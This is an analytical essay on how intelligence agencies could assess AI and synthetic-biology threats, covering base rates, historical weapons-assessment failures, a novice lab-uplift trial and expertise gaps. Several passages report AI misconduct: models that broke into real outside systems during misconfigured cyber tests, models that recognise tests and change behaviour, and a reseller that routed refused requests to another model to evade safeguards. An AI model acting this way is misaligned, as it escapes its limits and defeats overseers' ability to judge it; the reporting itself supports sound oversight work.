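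Intelligence collection on commercial technology could also damage customers' trust in American technology firms, which sell to foreigners worried about American surveillance and employ many foreign engineers. In October 2022 President Biden issued an order barring agencies from intercepting communications for the commercial advantage of American companies. The European Commission relied on the limits in that order when it approved transfers of personal data to the United States the next year. A large programme of secret collection on foreign biotechnology start-ups could endanger such arrangements even if its purpose were security, because outsiders could not verify that purpose.

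The directive on intelligence priorities has become less explicit about the harm to commercial interests and privacy if signals collection were exposed. The 2015 version told officials to weigh that harm. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that the 2021 revision dropped the passage and mentions only the risk of exposing the priorities themselves. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said at the time that the underlying presidential limits still applied.

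There are also too many companies to review individually. An analyst who spent one hour on each of the 400,000 Chinese firms with high-tech status would need more than 200 years of working time. Screening them by computer would be quicker but would produce many false alarms for analysts to check. Suppose that 40 of the firms matter, and that a program catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 36 important companies and about 4,000 unimportant ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be worth an analyst's time. The agencies make a similar argument in the foreword to their 2026 assessment, where they caution against treating every problem in the world as a direct or equal threat to the United States.

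These are strong objections to more secret collection, especially collection involving American firms. They hardly apply to reading foreign companies' published papers and testing their released models, which invades nobody's privacy and would have been enough to show that DeepSeek deserved serious attention. The work takes little labor once an agency knows where to look. For Zegart's study of DeepSeek, one research assistant with AI tools gathered detailed career histories for 201 of the 223 people named on the company's five papers. Knowing where to look is harder, but in mid-2024 an analyst could have asked a few AI researchers at Stanford which Chinese companies to watch.

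## Why is misuse hard to detect, and how have past assessments gone wrong?

An agency that has found the right company or laboratory to watch must still work out what the people there intend. Matheny told the House committee that this is especially hard in AI and synthetic biology because misuse of either leaves few signatures. Making nuclear weapons, by comparison, leaves many signatures.

### Uranium plants and fermentation tanks

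Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A uranium bomb normally needs about 90%, and enriching uranium that far takes an industrial plant. The one the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War covered 44 acres. Modern centrifuge plants are far smaller, and Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow. Western agencies still knew about it before Iran admitted to it in 2009. Tunnelling leaves heaps of rock, few firms make centrifuge parts, and inspectors can find traces of uranium by wiping a wall. Enrichment also has a peaceful use, since most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium, but the world has so few enrichment plants that analysts can study each one.

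A vaccine factory and a biological weapons factory both grow microbes in tanks, stop them from escaping and guard the stocks. Thousands of sites around the world do something similar. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company also looks much the same from outside whether they are designing a drug or a toxin.

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears where there is a weapons programme than where there isn't:

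odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign with a programme ÷ chance of the sign without one).

Suppose the odds that a certain kind of site hides a weapons programme are 1 to 10,000. If a secret enrichment hall is a thousand times more likely at a weapons site than elsewhere, finding one raises the odds to 1 to 10. An analyst learns almost nothing from finding a fermentation tank if one is only twice as likely at a weapons site, because the odds rise only to 1 to 5,000.

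Several weak signs of misuse can together be strong evidence. Four signs that each multiply the odds of misuse by five would together multiply them by 625, but only if the signs are independent. Secrecy, army funding and high-containment laboratories often occur together in legitimate research on defences against disease, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be too suspicious.

### Who sees the partial signs

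Some signs do exist, and most of them reach a private company before they reach a government.

| Sign | Who sees it first | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for DNA or equipment | Suppliers, customs officers | Ordinary research |
| Hiring, collaborations, publications | Employers, colleagues, journals | Commercial secrecy, changes of career |
| Large data centres | Electricity companies, satellite operators | Any AI or cloud business |
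| Patterns of account use | AI developers, resellers of access | Privacy, or living in a blocked country |

A large data centre is AI's closest equivalent to a uranium enrichment plant. Finding one can show that somebody is able to train a frontier model, but not what the model is for. Once a model is finished, someone can misuse it with only a laptop and an account.

A halt in publication can be more informative than the publications themselves. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. He could notice their absence because he knew who should have been publishing.

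According to *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026), the US federal government invests virtually nothing in monitoring such signs in biology, which include DNA orders, equipment sales and publication patterns. The November 2026 screening policy should help with DNA orders, but it doesn't cover ordinary laboratory equipment.

### Five cases from one company's logs

AI developers can often see what a user is asking for, which satellite imagery cannot show. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which working scientists had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and stated, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

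The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier (a program that screens requests) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity. Such work could help people design vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Together, these facts worried Anthropic enough to investigate.

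Anthropic's investigators found a platform that sold dozens of life scientists access to Anthropic's service in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform used an arrangement under which Anthropic kept no record of the content, and its developer had built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

In another case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the scientist to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. A customer of a different reseller had a stronger model draft a whole grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the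 virus.

In the last two cases, scientists were studying venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the proteins' identities vague in progress reports for a national research programme. That looks suspicious, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to guard unpublished work.

Anthropic treats the scientists' disguised accounts as a sign that they knew they had to hide. But the disguises are weak evidence of anything sinister, because Anthropic blocks access from whole countries, and a cancer researcher in one of them would also have to disguise an account. The scientists in the venom and toxin cases lost their accounts for evading that regional block. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

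Anthropic argues that AI companies are gaining a view of real-world misuse that governments lack, and the cases support this, but its evidence has limits. Anthropic chose the cases, outsiders can't check them, and in the same report it accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models. The logs also give only hints of what anyone did in a laboratory, and the developer has no logs when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

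Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow all beneficial work while blocking all harmful work, because classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent. The company wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. These checks would help against impostors, but would be less effective against real scientists at respectable institutes with a secret second purpose, like the many the Soviet Union once employed.

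### The Soviet programme that outsiders underestimated

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its secret programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, estimated that it grew to roughly 30,000 people at about 40 sites.

American analysts had satellite photographs of suspicious Soviet facilities, reports from emigrants and, after 1979, news of an anthrax outbreak that had killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. By 1984 the US government was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. But it didn't know how large the programme was, or that a supposedly civilian organisation ran much of it.

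Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. In 1980 the CIA showed its evidence to a specialist, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who found the Soviet account plausible and was still saying so in 1988. An epidemiologist could have tested that account with a list of where the victims had been and a record of the wind, and a pathologist could have tested it with tissue samples, but Meselson had none of these.

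After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk and mapped the victims' movements. In 1994 the team reported that most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and these showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. Once he had access to the evidence, Meselson corrected his earlier assessment.

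Defectors revealed the scale of Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989, and Alibek reached the United States in 1992. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, helped question Pasechnik and knew enough to judge his answers. In January 1991 Kelly joined an American and British visit to four Biopreparat sites. By his account, he asked a technician at a site in Siberia what the laboratory was working on and learned that it was smallpox, which the laboratory wasn't supposed to have.

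Most of Biopreparat's scientists might have answered an interviewer honestly and passed, because they believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic mentions them as a parallel to its own cases for this reason. Alibek described colleagues who learned the real purpose of the work only when they were promoted into an inner circle.

### Iraq's trucks

In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, known to American officials as Curveball, arrived in Germany and told its foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. His story was believable because United Nations inspectors had found Iraq's fixed plants in the 1990s, and an Iraqi official had told them that his government once considered mobile ones. Mobile plants would also explain why satellites had detected nothing, so the lack of satellite evidence did not count against his claim.

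The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on Curveball's interviews. Because they all came from one man, the later reports added little to the first. Other sources seemed to support him, but the agency had already judged one of them a fabricator, and its warning did not reach the analysts who relied on that source. Satellite images showed a wall across the path the trucks supposedly used at one site, and analysts explained it away.

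German officials would not let the CIA question Curveball. The only American intelligence official known to have met him before the war was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, who doubted his reliability. The employee repeated his doubts just before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims about the trucks to the United Nations in February 2003. A superior answered that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball knew.

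The technical detail in Curveball's account had impressed analysts, but nobody on the American side got the chance to test it by questioning him. Someone who had run the kind of plant he described could have asked what the crew did when a batch failed, or who had trained them.

American intelligence agencies did ask specialists after the invasion of Iraq, when coalition forces found two suspicious trailers in the north of the country. Two military teams thought the trailers were weapons laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency then sent nine American and British civilian experts, who all agreed that they were not, because they lacked equipment that a weapons laboratory would need. The experts sent their findings to Washington on 27 May 2003. The next day, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper calling the trailers the strongest evidence yet that Iraq was hiding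 a biological weapons programme.

Kelly, who had questioned Pasechnik 14 years earlier, examined the trailers and also rejected the idea. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the invasion, later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story.

### Vogel on equipment and skill

Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of intelligence who trained as a chemist, argues that analysts assessing biological weapons consistently give too much weight to equipment and published methods, which are easy to list, and too little to tacit knowledge and the social setting, such as who trained the staff and whether teams tell each other what they have learned. Her 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* examines both the Iraqi trucks and the poliovirus made at Stony Brook. The poliovirus method was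 published, but part of it relied on a preparation that experienced scientists had trouble making reliably from written instructions.

*Analytic Outreach for Intelligence* (Vogel and Knight, 2014) describes a 2012 workshop in London where intelligence officers and academics debated two models of biotechnology. In the "biotech revolution" model, knowledge and materials spread steadily, so more and more people can make a weapon. The "biotech evolution" model is based on decades of case studies, in which useful innovations typically took about 35 years to mature and depended on teams who built up skill together.

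Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, applied the evolution model to weapons programmes. The Soviet programme lasted 60 years and the American one 25, but she judged the American one better at using what its people knew. When an American team developed a product, one of its members moved with it to the next stage and helped solve problems there. Soviet secrecy kept teams apart, which prevented the programme from making full use of its people's knowledge. Fear and suspicion similarly held back South Africa's smaller programme.

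Intelligence officers at the workshop complained that they saw very little evidence of anyone developing biological weapons and far too much information about biotechnology in general. One said that biological weapons were often the lowest priority for managers and policymakers. Others said that agencies relied on generalists and struggled to keep experienced analysts. An officer also cited press reports that al-Qaeda had spent about $2,000 on biological weapons, compared with nearly $500,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and wondered why biological attacks were so rare if the means were so widely available.

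Vogel's argument fits Iraq better than the Soviet Union. It explains why Biopreparat achieved less than its size suggests, but an analyst who accepted it in 1980 might have underestimated the programme even further. The 35-year figure is also an uncertain guide to weapons, because a commercial product has to be safe, reliable and profitable, while a weapon can kill people without being any of these.

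### Does AI supply the missing skill?

AI has revived this dispute because a chatbot might give a novice some of the advice that used to require a mentor. Nabi writes that the knowledge threshold for developing biological weapons "has collapsed", citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity group SecureBio, makes a more careful case. It divides laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The paper argues that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, so security officials shouldn't count on inexperience to protect the public.

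Quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article on AI and biological weapons. The best evidence for this view is a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which put novices in a real laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.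 The virus they used is common in gene therapy.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance. In growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More AI users also reached nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest decrease and a large increase. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

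The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. Its designers had planned for about 14 successes without AI and 31 with it, and the shortfall left them only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect of an AI that doubled the odds of finishing. The tasks were also simpler than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to carry one product through every stage. The models tested are now well over a year old.

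Some of the failures had little to do with poor lab technique. In a review for SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI users' transcripts and notebooks. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting work at the bench. The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

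The models had often given bad advice on this choice, which participants could make entirely on a screen. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The 41% probably overstates how well the rest of the group would have done had they chosen correctly, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the result weakens the idea that tacit knowledge alone explains the trial's outcome.

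AI helps novices more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than novices using them, so a person who learns to use them well may get more out of them.

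People with some university training in biology may be more of a concern than complete novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they could gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can spot a wrong answer. This is difficult to test. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls for trials every six months and for new designs that would measure the effect on experts. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

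Developers' own tests haven't settled how much AI models help people do dangerous biological research. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using one of two AI models. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results, and Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with such research, and that it can no longer say this of its current models.

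The Active Site trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn ordinary students into competent virologists in eight weeks. Nabi's claim of a collapse was therefore too strong for the models he named. No comparable result has been published for the models of December 2026, and the corrected mistakes are a reason to expect these models to help more than those in the trial did.

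### What specialists can correct

Specialists are most useful when they have an object to examine or a claim to check. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, partly because of yellow spots on leaves that refugees had brought out. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist, argued that the spots were pollen-filled bee droppings, and later research supported their explanation. An agency that consulted only weapons experts would not have thought to ask a bee biologist.

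Specialists are less reliable at forecasting. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in prediction contests) to predict the results of the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it to finish the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the large benefit they implied did not appear.

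A specialist also can't make officials listen, as the nine experts in Iraq discovered, and usually can't tell what a scientist privately intends. A virologist could warn Anthropic that the experiments in a grant application might make a virus more dangerous, but finding out whether the military institute wanted a vaccine or a weapon may take an informant as senior as Pasechnik or Alibek.

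## Where does the expertise sit, and how large is the gap?

The nine experts who inspected the Iraqi trailers knew what a weapons laboratory needs and could examine the trailers from the inside. Officials assessing a new AI model or an engineered microbe may have nobody who understands it. Even with the right specialists, they may have no access to the unreleased model or the developer's internal records, or they may lack the chips or laboratory to run their own tests. People call all three problems an "expertise gap", but hiring more specialists fixes only the first.

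### Where new AI specialists go

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 63% of people who earned AI doctorates from North American computing departments in 2024 took their first jobs at companies, 32% at universities and 2% in government. The rest were self-employed, out of work or doing something else. The figures come from a yearly survey of the departments.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government |
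|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 |

The government column is the total minus the other two columns. Nine people is a tiny intake, especially since the survey covers both Canada and the United States. If all nine had joined American intelligence agencies, each of the 18 agencies would, at that rate, average one new AI doctorate every two years. The number is rising from a very low base, though, and most of the growth since 2022 has gone to universities, whose staff can advise a government without working for a company it is assessing.

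The survey is good evidence that few new specialists choose government, but it doesn't show how many already work there. It covers only 442 people in these three sectors, while by a broader definition American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in AI-related software fields that year. It also leaves out later career moves, engineers without doctorates, and contractors who do government work from private offices. The intelligence agencies don't publish how many AI specialists they have. The NSA is often described as the country's largest employer of mathematicians, some of whom presumably work on AI.

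Pay is the usual explanation. The main federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, and senior scientific posts can pay about $30,000 more. AI companies pay more than that even for security staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs showing that most counterintelligence jobs at these companies pay $200,000 to $500,000. Researchers can earn far more. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Such offers are rare, but an ordinary research job at a leading developer often pays more than twice the federal limit when company shares are included.

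But universities also pay much less than AI companies, and they hired 16 times as many of the new doctorate holders as government did. Academics can publish their work and choose their problems, which a classified job rarely allows. Security clearances also normally go only to American citizens. Some 55% of the 6,000 graduates in the broader count were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and higher federal salaries would not make them eligible.

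### Who has the models and the chips

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Universities built one alone and five jointly with companies. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical importance or influence, so it isn't complete. But no government is publicly known to have built its own frontier model. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, so outsiders could seldom have repeated the work even with enough chips.

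Governments once had a large share of the world's AI computing. The private sector's share doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Public machines grew about 1.8 times a year, while private ones grew 2.7 times. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, by Epoch AI's count.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies like these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. That was 17 times as much as two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though each estimate could be off by a third or more.

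In 2025, the Energy Department announced Solstice, which it said would be the largest AI supercomputer at its laboratories. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which scientists in many fields will share. By Epoch's conversion rates, those chips equal about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025.

This shortage of computing power matters a lot for building a frontier model and much less for testing one. A GPT-6.2 Astra run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range typically cost under $200, so a tester with a modest budget can afford many runs if the developer provides the model. Computing power limits testers when they want to retrain a model, for instance to find out whether someone could remove its safeguards, or to repeat a developer's experiments at full size.

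### Biology is harder to count

No comparable figures exist for synthetic biology. National surveys count biologists in general, and may list an expert in engineering yeast as a biochemist, a chemical engineer or a software developer.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up in 2022, consulted more than 1,800 people and organisations and reviewed classified material for its report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). In the chapter on the federal workforce, *Equip the U.S. Government with Necessary Biotechnology Resources and Expertise*, the commission said the country lacked a common language for defining biotechnology jobs and skills. It wanted NIST to write definitions, and the government's personnel office to work out how many federal posts contribute to biotechnology and how many such posts agencies will need in five and ten years.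 Any figure for the federal shortage will be a guess until that work is done.

The commission was more definite about clearances, finding that too few of the government's own biotechnology staff had them. Some experts at the health and agriculture departments could not see classified information highly relevant to their jobs, and the departments struggled to get such information promptly even to cleared employees. So an intelligence agency might have alarming information about a foreign laboratory while a federal scientist who could interpret it doesn't know it exists. Recruiting from industry would not fix this lack of access inside government.

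Congress is also short of technical experts. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had analysed new technologies for its members. The Government Accountability Office now does some of this work, but the commission said it needed at least 50 more scientists and engineers.

In some parts of biology, though, the government is far better equipped than industry. The Army, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health all run laboratories built for the most dangerous pathogens, and few companies have anything similar. Companies lead in making DNA, engineering cells for production and designing proteins by computer. An agency can ask federal scientists whether a virus has become more transmissible, but it will probably need somebody from industry to explain how well a new DNA synthesiser works.

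Pay is also less of an obstacle in biology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for biochemists and biophysicists at a little over $100,000 in 2024, well within the federal scale. The government has been losing biologists for other reasons. In March 2025 HHS announced plans to shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, a cut across every kind of job, including scientific ones. Matheny's claim that the experts work mostly in the private sector therefore holds for frontier AI but for only part of synthetic biology.

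### What METR was allowed to see

Even if a government hired excellent AI researchers, it would still have to ask companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has some of the most skilled evaluators outside the companies, and its experience shows how much this access matters. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

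In August, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). In one section, the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block their review but did neither.

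Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled government evaluator who read only the public version would probably have thought better of the monitoring.

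Anthropic widened METR's access that same month. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

The first results of wider access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. Using private data, METR's evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

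Most of the public can't check that judgement. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That motive is reasonable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR's access to the redacted evidence narrowed the disagreement but didn't settle it. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

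A company may not know what its own records contain. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts in August at the request of METR, an outside organization, noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have done, and found no others as serious.

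Even an evaluator with complete access could misjudge a model. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Rost acknowledges that his wider comparison of six oversight arrangements rests on one person's ratings, but the problem of models behaving differently under test is well documented, and it affects developers as much as governments.

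### Doing the work and discussing it

How many specialists a government needs depends on what they will have to do. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field, such as training a model or working out why a cell culture keeps dying. People with *interactional expertise* can't do the work, but they can discuss it competently because they have spent a long time among people who do it.

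Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades studying physicists who look for gravitational waves, but he couldn't have built a detector. In an experiment reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

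Most security assessment needs interactional expertise, the ability to question specialists about their work without necessarily being able to do it. An analyst with this expertise can read a company's technical paper, notice that an obvious test is missing, ask about it, and judge whether the reply is evasive. Such an analyst could have questioned Curveball, or recognised early how good DeepSeek's papers were without being able to train its model.

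Assessors need contributory expertise when they have to make something or get something to work. To build Zero Energy, UK AISI needed people who could secure a network. Testers also have to get the best performance out of a model, because a clumsy attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. In biology, assessors may need a virologist with the tacit knowledge that published methods leave out.

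An intelligence agency therefore needs a fair number of people who can talk knowledgeably with OpenAI's researchers, and a smaller group who can build and run tests. It doesn't need to match OpenAI's research staff. By that standard, the 2% of new doctorates who enter government is less alarming than it looks, provided some of them end up in the offices that do assessments.

One weakness of interactional expertise is that people who learn a field by talking to its practitioners tend to absorb their assumptions too. If nearly all of those practitioners work for a handful of companies, an analyst may adopt the industry's view of which dangers are serious. A colleague who can run the experiment has some protection, because the result may contradict what practitioners believe.

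This expertise is also slow to acquire. The biotechnology commission recommended training for federal employees, with content updated every year, and a "deep dive" course for diplomats. Some staff would take refresher courses every two or three years. These courses would help officials follow a briefing and know when to call a specialist. They would not replace the years of conversation that Collins had, and in AI a refresher every three years would come several generations of models too late.

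### What companies don't know

AI companies have an expertise gap too, because governments hold knowledge about weapons that companies can't legally obtain. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret in the United States even if a private citizen works it out independently. A developer therefore can't simply hire someone to judge whether a chatbot's answer about a warhead is dangerous.

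Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The agency's specialists supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025, the company announced that the classifier had been right 96% of the time in early tests on invented conversations. Building it required both the agency's weapons knowledge and Anthropic's model.

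Secret knowledge can also produce the asset gain that Goemans and colleagues describe, for example when a government uses a model together with classified instructions for making a weapon. A company that tests the same model without those instructions may find nothing alarming, and it can't estimate what it has missed because it doesn't know what they contain. Even if the company tests competently and reports honestly, its safety report could understate how much the model would help a hostile state with its own weapons programme.

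The government's knowledge is not always current. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so hardly anyone still working has practical experience making such weapons. The agencies' advantage in biology comes more from defensive research and from what defectors and informants have told them about other countries' programmes.

Companies and intelligence agencies also each hold threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking whom and how, that the other lacks. Anthropic could see scientists disguising their accounts, but had no reliable way to find out whom they worked for. An intelligence agency might know that, but not what the scientists had asked a chatbot. In December 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had been briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's work in AI. One current and two former officials confirmed the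 programme, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). Companies don't always find such contacts useful. Military investigators told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, that they were helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives called the help one-sided.

Governments also hide how they use AI in diplomacy and intelligence, and suppliers have commercial reasons not to discuss failures, as *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) notes. The paper argues that governments have only a limited ability to examine the systems they deploy. An agency can thus come to depend on a model whose maker hasn't disclosed its weaknesses and hasn't been told what the agency uses it for.

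### "Rarely been involved in national security"

When Matheny used this phrase in 2023, it fairly described the leading AI companies, apart from Google and a few others with defence work. OpenAI's published rules included a general ban on military uses of its models until January 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

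Former officials have also joined the companies. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, to its board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. In November 2026, two months after Dan Driscoll resigned as Secretary of the Army, OpenAI hired him, partly to help its teams understand what national security institutions need. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an American University professor's concern about conflicts of interest.

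The companies are recruiting below the top level too. Ma reports these totals for counterintelligence hires, which Reuters compiled from Revelio's data:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

That makes 71 people at three companies in less than a year. Some may not have come from government, since the figures describe their jobs and not their previous employers. But *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The companies have good reason to worry, since in October 2026 the authorities arrested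 an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a listening device in a company conference room.

Journalists disagree about why AI companies recruit intelligence veterans. Ma and Constantin describe a defence against spies. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) attributes the recruitment of former agency chiefs to the pursuit of government contracts and a wish to reassure the administration. Both explanations can be true, since someone hired to guard against moles does a very different job from a former director on an advisory council.

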